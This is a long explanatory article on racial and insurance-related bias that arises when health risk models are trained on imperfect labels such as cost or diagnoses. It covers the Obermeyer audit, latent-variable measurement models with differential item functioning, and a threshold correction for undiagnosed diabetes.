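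This is a good measure of how unequal the groups' health was, but it probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The simulation only replaced White patients with Black ones, so sick White patients below the threshold could not gain a place. It also used the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which a hospital enrolling people in advance wouldn't know.

Most enrolment decisions involved a doctor, who might have noticed that a patient was sicker than the score suggested. To check whether this happened, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size.

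| How the places are filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
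| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The difference between the actual Black share of enrolled patients and the share expected from random selection among patients with similar scores was small enough to be due to chance. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than a random selection would have had. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, for instance by excluding people in nursing homes, so the figures don't reflect doctors' judgement alone. Still, they give little reason to rely on human review to correct a biased score.

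### Training on three different labels

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total costs. Another predicted *avoidable costs*, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None of the models used race. They were trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest, where the researchers looked at the patients each model placed in roughly the top 3%.

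| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients in each model's high-risk group had far more than their share of all three outcomes, so a developer could defend any of the models as accurate. Yet the Black share of the high-risk group almost doubled between the first model and the last. Obermeyer and colleagues call this *label choice bias*.

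The choice of label also affected how well the models identified sick patients of any race. The people selected by the model that predicted chronic conditions had 41% more of those conditions than the people selected by the model that predicted total costs, but they accounted for 27% less of total spending.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original audit on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then used the same sample, inputs and training process to predict an index combining health and cost, instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

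Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found that models trained to predict high spending in a nationally representative US survey inherited a racial bias. It reduced the bias with statistical adjustments, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues argue that a better label makes such adjustments unnecessary. In a later guide, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors reported that the problem they had found most often in their work on algorithmic bias was algorithms aimed at the wrong target. They advised developers to concentrate on the target rather than the inputs. But inputs can still matter when only a poor label is available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a cost model with fewer predictors was better at finding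 high-need patients.

### The case for predicting cost

Predicting cost was reasonable in several ways. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Cost data are also accurate, and every insurer has them. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to identify expensive patients to reduce spending. For the second group, cost is the outcome they want to predict, so the label has no proxy error.

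The main reply is that care management, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, saves money mostly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A programme meant to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. The experiment shows that total cost is a poor label even for this purpose. The model trained on avoidable costs identified patients who accounted for 15% more of those costs than the patients identified by the total-cost model, and the Black share of its high-risk group was 1.5 times as large.

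This is a strong argument against predicting total cost, but it doesn't show which of the other labels is best. All three labels are proxies for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A very ill patient may gain little from a nurse's help, while a patient with one badly managed condition may gain a great deal. To learn which label best identifies the people the programme helps, the hospital would need to give places to some eligible patients at random and compare their later health with that of the eligible patients who didn't get one.

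The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it counts only diagnosed conditions and patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses as a result, the count understates the gap in health. Later researchers reanalysed the data with a latent-variable model, which treats several health measures as imperfect signs of the same underlying health.

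The programme may also change the relationship between cost and need, since enrolled patients receive care that others do not. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the original audit assumed the same error rates for patients inside and outside the programme, and warn that ignoring such differences may make a model less reliable. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used, so this criticism applies more to the cost label than to their finding about health.

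### Auditing the score again

The hospital's records are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates them. Modenesi and colleagues used 48,784 patient-years of it in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). They first converted each commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions so they could compare it with patients' health.

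On average, the converted score looked excellent. It predicted 1.35 conditions per patient-year, and the data contained 1.36. The conversion made this likely, because Modenesi and colleagues had fitted it to the number of conditions in another part of the same dataset. They then sorted patient-years into five *pockets*, groups of people who were similar in the features that predict illness, and found errors in every one:

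- In the pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, a third of the total, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions.
- In the four healthier pockets, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. The largest overprediction was for patients who had high earlier costs but no routine laboratory tests.

These errors cancelled out in the overall average. A second grouping of the data separated out the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease. The score predicted 4.3 conditions for this group, but the actual number was 7.7.

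The score also underpredicted the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Part of this gap arose because the score underpredicted illness for everyone in the sickest group, which contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. But the score also erred more for Black patients than for White patients within the same group, by 0.61 conditions in the sickest one. Correcting the predictions for very sick people in general would address the first problem but leave this difference within groups.

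Modenesi and colleagues used two simpler models to isolate the effect of the label. The model trained on conditions had a Black–White gap of only 0.13. The model trained on cost overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, another large gap that an audit of race alone would have missed. At the same predicted cost, women tended to be less ill than men. The commercial score had a much smaller gap between women and men, 0.11, possibly because the simpler model predicted the logarithm of cost. On that scale, an increase from $100 to $1,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $100,000, so routine visits by fairly healthy people have more influence.

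Because the data are synthetic, these figures may not match those for the hospital's real patients. The method also requires a better measure of health need than cost to compare the predictions with.

Some audits try to find the cause of a disparity as well as its size. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested one on simulated patients, whose data they had generated with a known cause of disparity. The audit takes input columns that might be misleading the model, replaces a disadvantaged group's values with those of a reference group, and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether the group's recorded outcomes disagree with the predictions unusually often, which could indicate bad labels. (Roy and colleagues call the suspect columns "proxies", but these are inputs to the model, not proxy outcomes.)

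The audit was correct in all 144 cases when it examined the right columns and only one cause was present at a time. The researchers then simulated 48 cases in which misleading inputs caused a disparity, but had the audit examine unrelated columns. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to bad labels in the other 12. Nothing in its output distinguished the 36 false negatives from correct findings of no material disparity. Another 48 cases had both causes, but the audit could report only one. It reported misleading inputs in 21 cases and bad labels in 27.

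The audit's successes in simulation may not apply to a label like cost. The simulated label errors were random, affected about 40% of uninsured patients, and made outcomes disagree with predictions. Spending was accurately recorded and consistently lower for Black patients, so the commercial score could predict it about equally well for both groups, and a check for disagreement would probably have found little. The audit also compared every case with a matched simulation that had no disparity, and a real hospital has no such comparison.

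### What has changed in practice

Optum, the company that sells the algorithm, worked with the researchers but publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients (Morse, Healthcare Finance News, 2019). The hospital's enrolment figures weaken this defence, because doctors there had other information and the people enrolled were still no sicker than a random selection with similar scores.

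On 25 October 2019, the day after the study was published, New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Government Technology. Obermeyer and colleagues offered other developers free help with removing bias, as their funder NIHCM announced. Milliman (2020) tested its own risk models using the study's definition of bias.

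The California Welfare and Institutions Code covers algorithms that assess the risks of people in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It requires these algorithms to reduce racial and other biases by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors other than cost and past use of care. An algorithm may use cost as an input or a label, but one that relied on cost alone would not comply.

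The state's health department has also developed a standard algorithm for Medi-Cal insurers. DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) describes a part that looks for underuse of care by predicting which people with known health risks will not engage with recommended care. As of July 2025, the department had validated the algorithm but had not decided whether to formally adopt it. Looking for underuse should help find people whom a cost model would rank too low, but it relies on recorded health risks, so it could miss people with undiagnosed illnesses.

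## Estimating health from several imperfect indicators

A model trained on chronic conditions finds sicker patients than a model trained on cost, but the number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, point out that removing racial bias from one proxy for health does not guarantee that other proxies are free of it. They propose that developers collect several imperfect measures, use them to estimate underlying health and train the model to predict that, rather than search for the single best label.

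The statistical tools come from psychology and social science. A *factor model* explains why several observed variables rise and fall together by assuming that each depends partly on the same latent variable. A *structural equation model* combines this with regressions, so it can also describe what predicts the latent variable. (When the true outcome is a yes or no, researchers use latent-class models instead.)

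### The model, step by step

Boeschoten and colleagues use a *multiple-indicator, multiple-cause* (MIMIC) model. The indicators are eight measures from the year being predicted: the number of active chronic conditions, total cost, avoidable cost and five clinical measurements. The "causes" are race and features from the year before, such as age, earlier diagnoses and use of care. These variables need to predict health but don't have to cause it.

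Write H for a patient's health, scored so that higher values mean worse illness. Each indicator has a measurement equation:

Yⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼH + εⱼ

Here τⱼ is the indicator's average value when H is zero, and the *loading* λⱼ is how much the indicator changes when H rises by one unit. The error εⱼ covers everything else, such as a car accident that raises a healthy person's costs. A single structural equation then predicts health from the features:

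H = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ζ

The last term, ζ, is the part of health that the features do not predict.

Because nobody observes H, it has no natural unit. Doubling every patient's H and halving every loading would leave the indicators unchanged. Researchers usually set one loading to 1, which gives H the same unit as that indicator. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, compare this to measuring a distance in both kilometres and miles, where setting the loading for the kilometre measurement to 1 expresses the latent distance in kilometres. The choice of loading affects the unit of H but not the ranking of patients.

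The other loadings come from the covariances between indicators. This step relies on *conditional independence*, which means that among people with the same health, an unusually high value on one indicator is no guide to the values of the others. The indicators then covary only because they all depend on H. With the first loading set to 1, Cov(Y₁, Y₃) is λ₃Var(H) and Cov(Y₂, Y₃) is λ₂λ₃Var(H), so:

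λ₂ = Cov(Y₂, Y₃) / Cov(Y₁, Y₃)

If the two covariances are 6 and 2, the second loading is 3. Three indicators are enough for this calculation. Each extra indicator provides another estimate of the same loading, and Fu and Green note that a marked disagreement between estimates suggests that some assumption is wrong.

A hospital needs the eight indicators only to train the model. To score a new patient, it needs the features and the β coefficients.

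### Separating measurement from prediction

A simplified example with two equations shows what the model adds. Let x be the number of conditions a patient had last year, and let B be 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. H is in units of one chronic condition, and cost is in thousands of dollars:

Cost = 3H − 1.8B + error

H = 0.5x + 0.4B + error

The first equation describes measurement: hospitals spend $1,800 less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The second describes prediction: Black patients are on average 0.4 conditions sicker than White patients with the same history. Substituting the second into the first gives:

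Cost = 1.5x − 0.6B + error

A regression of cost on x and B recovers only this combined equation. The coefficient on B, −0.6, is the sum of +1.2 for worse health (3 × 0.4) and −1.8 for lower spending. A developer who treated cost as need would conclude that Black patients need less care than White patients with the same history, although they need more.

A second indicator can separate the two parts if it measures health equally well in both groups. Suppose a clinical index equals H plus random error, and regressing it on the same features gives 0.5x + 0.4B. Cost's loading on H is the ratio of the two coefficients on x, 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. The extra illness among Black patients should therefore raise their costs by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, but the cost regression gives −0.6, so the bias in cost is −1.8.

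### What the model did to the racial gap

Boeschoten and colleagues tested their proposal on the synthetic version of the hospital's data. They could not reproduce the commercial score exactly, so they used LASSO, a type of regression that drops weak predictors, to find the features from the previous year that best predicted it. The resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the commercial one. They used the same features to predict latent health, fitting their models on half the data and testing them on the other half.

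They also adjusted for race by including it as a predictor during training, then setting it to "Black" for every patient during scoring. Patients who differ only in race then receive the same score. (In a linear model, setting everyone to "White" would produce the same ranking.) Finally, they compared the number of chronic conditions among Black and White patients with the same score.

| Score | Conditions, White minus Black, at the same score | 95% interval |
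|---|---|---|
| Based on cost | −0.963 | −1.063 to −0.864 |
| Based on cost, adjusted for race | −0.577 | −0.677 to −0.478 |
| Based on latent health, adjusted for race | −0.051 | −0.113 to 0.012 |

Adjusting the cost-based score for race removed 40% of the gap. Switching to latent health as well removed 95%.

This is good evidence against the cost-based score, but weaker evidence that a latent variable is better than one well-chosen label. The number of conditions was one of the eight indicators, so the test was not independent of the model. Boeschoten and colleagues also did not train a score on conditions alone. That simpler remedy left only a small racial gap in Modenesi and colleagues' audit.

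The size of the improvement also suggests that the model is incomplete. In the two-equation example, holding race constant turns the cost prediction into 1.5x and the health prediction into 0.5x, which rank patients identically. The full model's cost and health predictions would also rank patients identically if, apart from race, the features affected cost only through health. Yet the two race-adjusted scores left very different gaps. Unless this is due to the way the cost-based score was built, some features must predict cost in ways that don't depend on health. Past spending is a likely candidate, since a patient used to seeing specialists may keep seeing them at any level of health. A more complete model would add a direct path from past spending to cost.

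Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, applied a similar model to the same data but left both cost measures out of the target. They then checked the score against each of the six remaining indicators. Black and White patients with the same score were similar in number of conditions, cholesterol and kidney function. However, Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure, and the groups also differed in anaemia.

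### Indicators that work differently for different groups

*Measurement invariance* means that an indicator has the same relationship to the true outcome in every group. Without it, the indicator shows *differential item functioning*, meaning that people with the same true outcome tend to get different values depending on their group. The term comes from testing, where an "item" is a question. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference between groups' average answers is not enough to show differential item functioning, because the groups may really differ in the trait the test measures.

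In a MIMIC model, researchers can test for it by letting race affect an indicator directly as well as through health:

Yⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼH + δⱼW + εⱼ

W is 1 for White patients and 0 for Black patients, so δⱼ is the difference in indicator j between equally ill White and Black patients. This version assumes the difference is the same at every level of health. If it grew as patients became sicker, the loading would have to vary by race too.

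For the logarithm of total cost, Boeschoten and colleagues estimated δ at 0.198. Since e^0.198 is 1.219, White patients cost 21.9% more than equally ill Black patients, with a 95% interval of 18.7% to 25.2%. Adding δ improved the model's fit by much more than chance would explain.

The direction of this difference needs checking, because the preprint, *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020), contradicts itself. Its text gives higher costs for White patients, but the note to its table defines δ as Black patients' deviation from White patients, which would mean the opposite. The published version repeats the note, but it also contains a new table on the racial gap that uses White minus Black, and it describes White patients as costing more at a given number of conditions. The original audit found the same. The note is therefore wrong, and all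 the estimates should be read as White minus Black:

| Indicator | δ, White minus Black at equal latent health | Group that looks sicker |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active chronic conditions | 0.453 | White |
| Total cost (log) | 0.198 | White |
| Avoidable cost (log) | −0.052 | Black |
| Blood pressure | −0.262 | Black |
| HbA1c (diabetes) | −0.343 | Black |
| Hematocrit (anaemia; lower is worse) | 0.250 | Black |
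| Creatinine (kidney failure) | −0.019 | Black |
| LDL cholesterol | −0.235 | Black |

The indicators have different units, so the sizes of most differences cannot be compared. The two cost measures are comparable, and the difference is much smaller for avoidable cost, which is about 5% lower for White patients at equal health. This supports the earlier finding that avoidable cost is a less biased label than total cost.

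White patients look sicker on total spending and diagnoses, while Black patients look sicker on all five clinical measurements and on the costs of emergencies and hospital stays. We would expect this pattern if Black patients received less routine care and doctors missed more of their illnesses. In that case, Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same number of diagnosed conditions, so they are also sicker at the same latent score, even though the gap in diagnosed conditions at that score is near zero. Kraus and Kern's results for blood sugar and blood pressure are consistent with this.

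### Bias that the indicators share

The model estimates bias in an indicator by comparing it with the others, so it cannot detect a bias that affects all of them. Suppose the clinical index in the two-equation example also understated Black patients' illness, by 0.4 conditions. The regression for the index would show no racial difference in health. The model would estimate the bias in cost at −0.6 instead of −1.8 and would treat the two groups as equally ill.

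In general, raising one group's average health by any amount c and lowering each of its δⱼ by λⱼc leaves every predicted indicator value unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that this shift is the only ambiguity in a standard model for yes/no items with at least three items, but that resolving it requires an outside assumption.

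Researchers usually resolve it by choosing an *anchor*, an indicator that they assume works the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example in which three of five test questions are fair and the other two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the model's scale. If the researcher uses the question with the 0.8 bias as the anchor, the three fair questions appear to be biased against that group by 0.8, and the group's average ability appears to be 0.8 higher than it is. The model still fits the data exactly as well as it would with a fair question as the anchor.

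The model cannot estimate a direct effect of race on all eight health indicators at once while race also predicts health. Boeschoten and colleagues estimated the effect on cost first, then repeated the procedure for the other indicators. If each estimate treated the other seven indicators as fair, the estimates cannot all be right, because all eight 95% intervals exclude zero. The pattern in the directions of the effects is still informative, but the 21.9% figure depends on indicators that the same analysis found to be biased.

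Chen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require choosing an anchor. It selects the version with the smallest total bias, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the δⱼ, from all those that fit equally well. When all items have equal loadings, this gives the right answer if more than half of them are fair. That assumption is reasonable for an exam, whose designers try to write fair questions and can replace the few that fail. It is much less safe for hospital records, where unequal access to care could bias most of the indicators in the same direction. Wallin and Huang list widespread bias in one direction among the field's unsolved problems.

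Letting every measurement equation differ by race does not solve the problem either. In simulations, Kraus and Kern scaled each group's indicators separately. This erased the real differences between the groups, and models that used the resulting scores as predictors treated the groups less fairly as those differences grew. Models with one set of measurement equations for everyone did better.

The best defence of the latent-variable approach is that the alternatives also rest on assumptions. A developer who trains a model on cost alone assumes that cost has no racial bias and ignores the indicators that suggest otherwise. Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that when the data cannot determine a value in the measurement model, it must come from knowledge of the subject. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with different anchors and reporting whether the conclusions change. A hospital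 could also test a random sample of patients to obtain an anchor that does not depend on who seeks care.

### Access to care, missing tests and treatment

Unequal access also threatens conditional independence. A patient who rarely sees a doctor tends to have both fewer diagnoses and lower costs than an equally ill patient who goes often. The model will therefore overestimate the first patient's health. Other pairs of indicators are also linked. Avoidable cost is part of total cost, so one hospital stay raises both, and kidney failure can cause anaemia directly.

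Researchers can drop an indicator that overlaps with another, or let the errors of particular indicators correlate, though correlated errors account only for overlap that the researchers have thought of. Fu and Green recommend measuring the outcome in different ways, so that the measures are less likely to share errors. For example, surveys asking patients about their health would add a source that does not depend on a diagnosis.

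Clinical measurements avoid some of the problems with diagnoses, but they exist only for patients who were tested. A common remedy, full-information maximum likelihood, fits the model to whatever indicators each patient has. It works if, given the recorded data, the decision to test was unrelated to what the missing result would have been. But doctors often order tests because of symptoms that aren't recorded. If they tested White patients routinely but Black patients only when they seemed unwell, the tested Black patients would be sicker than Black patients overall. Some of the apparent racial difference in the clinical measurements could therefore come from who was tested.

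Treatment complicates these measurements further, since a seriously ill patient whose medication works may have normal blood pressure and cholesterol. This may not be a fault for a care management programme, because a patient whose blood pressure is already under control may gain less from extra help than one with uncontrolled blood pressure.

### Linear equations and normal errors

Boeschoten and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes straight-line relationships and normally distributed errors. Health data often violate both assumptions. Many patients have no chronic conditions, a few have many, and costs are even more uneven. Taking logarithms helps with costs, but a poor fit from using the wrong curve can still be mistaken for bias. If illness raises an indicator faster among very sick people and one group contains more of them, a straight line will fit that group badly, and differential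 item functioning will seem to be present where none exists. Wallin and Huang describe a study of international mathematics and science tests in which a more flexible curve removed some of the apparent bias.

Structural equation models can handle yes/no and ordered indicators by assuming that each reflects an underlying continuous variable. Fu and Green suggest adding many yes/no measures into one index. In their simulations, the index's relationship with the latent variable became steadily closer to linear as the number of items rose from 5 to 20. Kraus and Kern allow for nonlinear predictions by first estimating each patient's latent health, then using that estimate as an ordinary label that any machine-learning method can learn to predict.

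A good fit is evidence for these assumptions but not for fairness. Kraus and Kern judged that their model of the six health indicators fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.91 out of a possible 1. The model could have had the same score even if all six indicators shared a large bias.

### Whether latent health is the right target

Latent health is also a proxy. It represents whatever the chosen indicators have in common, which might be illness, contact with the hospital or both. Adding more cost measures would move it towards spending, and more blood tests would move it towards the diseases they detect.

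Fu and Green show that, if errors are independent, the most precise estimate weights each rescaled indicator in proportion to λⱼ² divided by its error variance. An indicator that has little in common with the others therefore counts for little. This makes sense if the eight indicators are all attempts to measure one thing, but less sense if health is made up of separate problems, because a patient with failing kidneys needs care even if every other indicator is normal.

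For cases where no target is clearly the right one, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, combine several outcomes into an index with adjustable weights and calculate how much the choice of weights changes who is selected. For linear models, combining the outcomes before training gives the same result as combining separate predictions afterwards. On the hospital's synthetic data, the researchers found that the choice of target could change the selection of more patients than the choice between almost equally accurate models of one target.

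An index requires the hospital to state its priorities. The hospital could give kidney failure a large weight because the programme helps such patients, even if kidney function has little in common with the other indicators. Patients selected under every reasonable set of weights have a strong claim to a place, and the hospital can concentrate its review on those whose selection depends on the weights. However, an index does not correct measurement error, so a biased cost measure stays biased whatever its weight.

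## Diabetes screening: diagnosis as the measure of disease

A hospital could check its health indicators for shared bias by testing a random sample of people, including those who rarely see a doctor. The US government already does this for diabetes through the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews a representative sample of the population and takes blood samples.

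In the survey that Gwira, Fryar and Gu (2024) describe in *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*, interviewers ask people whether a health professional has ever told them they have diabetes. Those who say no count as having undiagnosed diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is at least 126 mg/dL or their HbA1c is at least 6.5%. Researchers can therefore train a model on the diagnoses alone, as if they had only medical records, and then check its predictions against both diagnosed and undiagnosed cases.

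Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard used a measurement model that corrects for missed diagnoses. They took their error rates from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022). *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* reports that about 16% of insured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of uninsured people with diabetes. The error is differential because the chance of a missed diagnosis varies with insurance status.

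Machine-learning researchers call this kind of data *positive and unlabeled* because some cases are labeled positive, while the rest are unlabeled, as are the healthy people. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the standard assumption that labeled and unlabeled cases have the same distribution of features. Diabetes diagnoses violate this assumption because uninsured people make up a larger share of undiagnosed cases than of diagnosed ones.

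### The threshold model

Mikhaeil and colleagues give each person a latent severity, u, which depends on their features. A person has diabetes if u is at least 0, but gets a diagnosis only if u is at least t + e. The threshold t is higher for uninsured people, who are assumed to need worse symptoms before a doctor finds the disease. The small term e varies from person to person and covers factors such as reluctance to see doctors. Since t and e are both positive, the model allows no false positives.

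Severity follows a logistic distribution centred on Xβ, a weighted sum of the features. Leaving e aside, this gives two ordinary logistic regressions that differ by a constant:

log-odds of disease = Xβ

log-odds of diagnosis = Xβ − t

Diagnoses alone can't distinguish a higher threshold from a lower rate of disease, so the thresholds have to come from outside the training data. The published rates are enough to calculate them:

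| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 14% | 14% |
| Log-odds of diabetes | −1.82 | −1.82 |
| Share of cases undiagnosed | 16% | 29% |
| People with a diagnosis | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Log-odds of a diagnosis | −2.02 | −2.20 |
| Threshold t | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Mikhaeil and colleagues round the first log-odds to −1.8 and get 0.21 and 0.38. They list these values with minus signs in their appendix because they add t to the log-odds there, but subtract it in the main text. Using the negative values in the main text's equation would lower the threshold for diagnosis and produce false positives.

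The calculation also leaves out e, which averages about 0.08 in the fitted model. Including it raises the implied undiagnosed shares to roughly 22% and 33%, so the model corrects for more missed cases than the published rates suggest.

The model in effect corrects a predicted risk of diagnosis by adding the threshold t back to the log-odds. A 7% risk of diagnosis becomes an 8.5% risk of disease for an insured person (t = 0.21) and a 9.9% risk for an uninsured one (t = 0.38).

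Under the threshold model, the sensitivity of records rises with risk rather than staying constant. Among uninsured people, doctors miss 31% of cases when the true risk is 2%, but only 19% when it is 50%. That seems plausible, since doctors test high-risk patients more often. The survey partly supports it. In Gwira and colleagues' figures, the undiagnosed share of cases falls from about 36% at ages 20–39 to 25% from age 60, as the model would predict. But the share is higher among people with obesity (33%) than among people of normal weight or less (24%). Since obesity greatly increases the risk of diabetes, a threshold that depends only on insurance can't reproduce both patterns.

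### How much the correction improved predictions

The evaluation used NHANES data from 2011 to 2018 that Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) had prepared for *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. The data cover about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70. Mikhaeil and colleagues trained a simple model that predicted diagnoses without using insurance status, a complex model that added insurance status, and the measurement model. For comparison, they trained a model on the disease itself.

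| | Simple | Complex | Measurement | Trained on disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Mean squared error | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Accuracy | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Share of predicted cases with diabetes | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Share of predicted non-cases without diabetes | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

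The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Mikhaeil and colleagues report this score multiplied by −2, so the table shows converted values. They don't define their mean squared error, but it can't compare predictions with individual outcomes, because it would then equal the Brier score.

Overall, the measurement model correctly classifies only 4 more people in every 1,000 than the simple model. The last two rows imply that about 14.6% of the sample had diabetes, so classifying everyone as healthy would have been right 85.4% of the time. They also imply that every model classified fewer than 5% of people as diabetic. Screening uses a much lower cut-off, so the accuracy figures are of little use for judging how well the models would screen people.

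The Brier score barely changes because a modest error in a predicted risk adds only the square of that error to the expected score. Raising a prediction from 8% to the correct 10% lowers the expected score by 0.02², or 0.0004.

The improvement is clearer in calibration. Both models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and the complex model underestimated it most for uninsured people. The predictions of the measurement model and the model trained on disease closely matched the actual rates for both insured and uninsured people.

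Adding insurance status hardly changed the overall scores, but it harmed the group with more missing diagnoses because it let the model learn that uninsured people receive fewer diagnoses. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found a similar pattern in medical images after relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Models that could more easily distinguish the groups lost more accuracy on the mislabelled group.

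### What changes for patients

Coots and colleagues cite evidence that people generally benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Under the threshold model, a clinic that applied this cut-off to the complex model's predictions would start screening insured people at a true risk of about 1.8% and uninsured people at about 2.2%. Uninsured people with risks between 1.5% and 2.2% would not be screened, even though they would generally benefit.

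Each of these people loses fairly little. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70, so screening someone with a 2% risk is worth 70 × 0.02 − 1, or 0.4. If screening costs $100, including the patient's time, the loss from missing it is $40. In their own study, adding race and ethnicity to a model based on age and body mass index greatly improved its calibration but was worth only about $1.50 per person. Most people were far from the cut-off, and those whose recommendation changed were close to it, where the choice to screen makes the least difference.

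The argument is weaker when screening is scarce. Coots and colleagues estimate that if only the riskiest half of Americans could be screened, the cut-off would be about 6%, and the complex model would leave uninsured people with true risks of up to 8.5% unscreened. For someone with an 8% risk, the loss by the same calculation is $460.

### Where the error rates came from

Mikhaeil and colleagues treat the error rates as prior knowledge, but Fang and colleagues had estimated them from NHANES, the same survey used in the evaluation. The estimates of 16% and 29% cover 2011 to 2020, which includes all the years in the evaluation. The 14% base rate also comes from the survey, since medwireNews, summarising the same research, gives 14.2% for 2017–2020. The correction therefore used nearly the right rates for the people it was tested on. The assumption of no false positives was also guaranteed to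 hold, because the survey counts everyone who reports a diagnosis as having diabetes.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that the threshold model works when the error rates are correct, but it doesn't show that a developer could get similar results by applying published rates to another population.

Published rates of undiagnosed diabetes vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. Fang and colleagues call a case "confirmed" if glucose and HbA1c are both high, and "persistent" if either is high after adjusting for normal variation in a person's results. In 2017–2020, 9.5% of all diabetes cases were undiagnosed by the first definition and 17.8% by the second. Gwira and colleagues, who required only one high result without this adjustment, found 28% in 2021–2023.

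Some of those extra cases are probably false alarms. *Diabetes diagnosis and management among insured adults across metropolitan areas* notes that NHANES has no follow-up test to confirm a high result. *Value of Laboratory Tests in Employer-Sponsored Health Risk Assessments* reports that only 70.4% of adults newly identified by fasting glucose in an earlier round of the survey still met the criterion when retested. Even with such errors, the blood tests measure diabetes much better than diagnoses do.

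A different estimate of undiagnosed diabetes could reverse the correction. *Type 2 diabetes detection and management among insured adults* estimated that 6.9 million of the 25.3 million insured Americans with diabetes in 2012 were undiagnosed, or 27%, compared with 24% in its figures for the uninsured. With a 14% base rate, these shares give thresholds of 0.36 for the insured and 0.32 for the uninsured, so the model would make the larger correction for the insured.

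Differences between groups are larger in other countries. In Bangladesh, *Socioeconomic Inequalities of Undiagnosed Diabetes in a Resource-Poor Setting* found that 53% of people with diabetes were undiagnosed. The share ranged from 36% in the richest fifth of the population to 76% in the poorest.

*Diabetes prevalence and diagnosis in US states* (Danaei, Friedman and colleagues, 2009) used NHANES to model how undiagnosed diabetes depends on social and health-care variables, then applied the model to another survey to estimate its prevalence in each state. This method accounts for differences between states in those variables, which a single rate would not, but it assumes that their relationship to undiagnosed diabetes is the same in every state.

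Related methods also need outside information. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) notes that most leading methods for positive and unlabeled data require the true prevalence, and that most existing methods assume it is the same in the training data and the target population. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses a known prevalence to limit a model's inferences about untested patients, which made them more plausible in a breast cancer case study.

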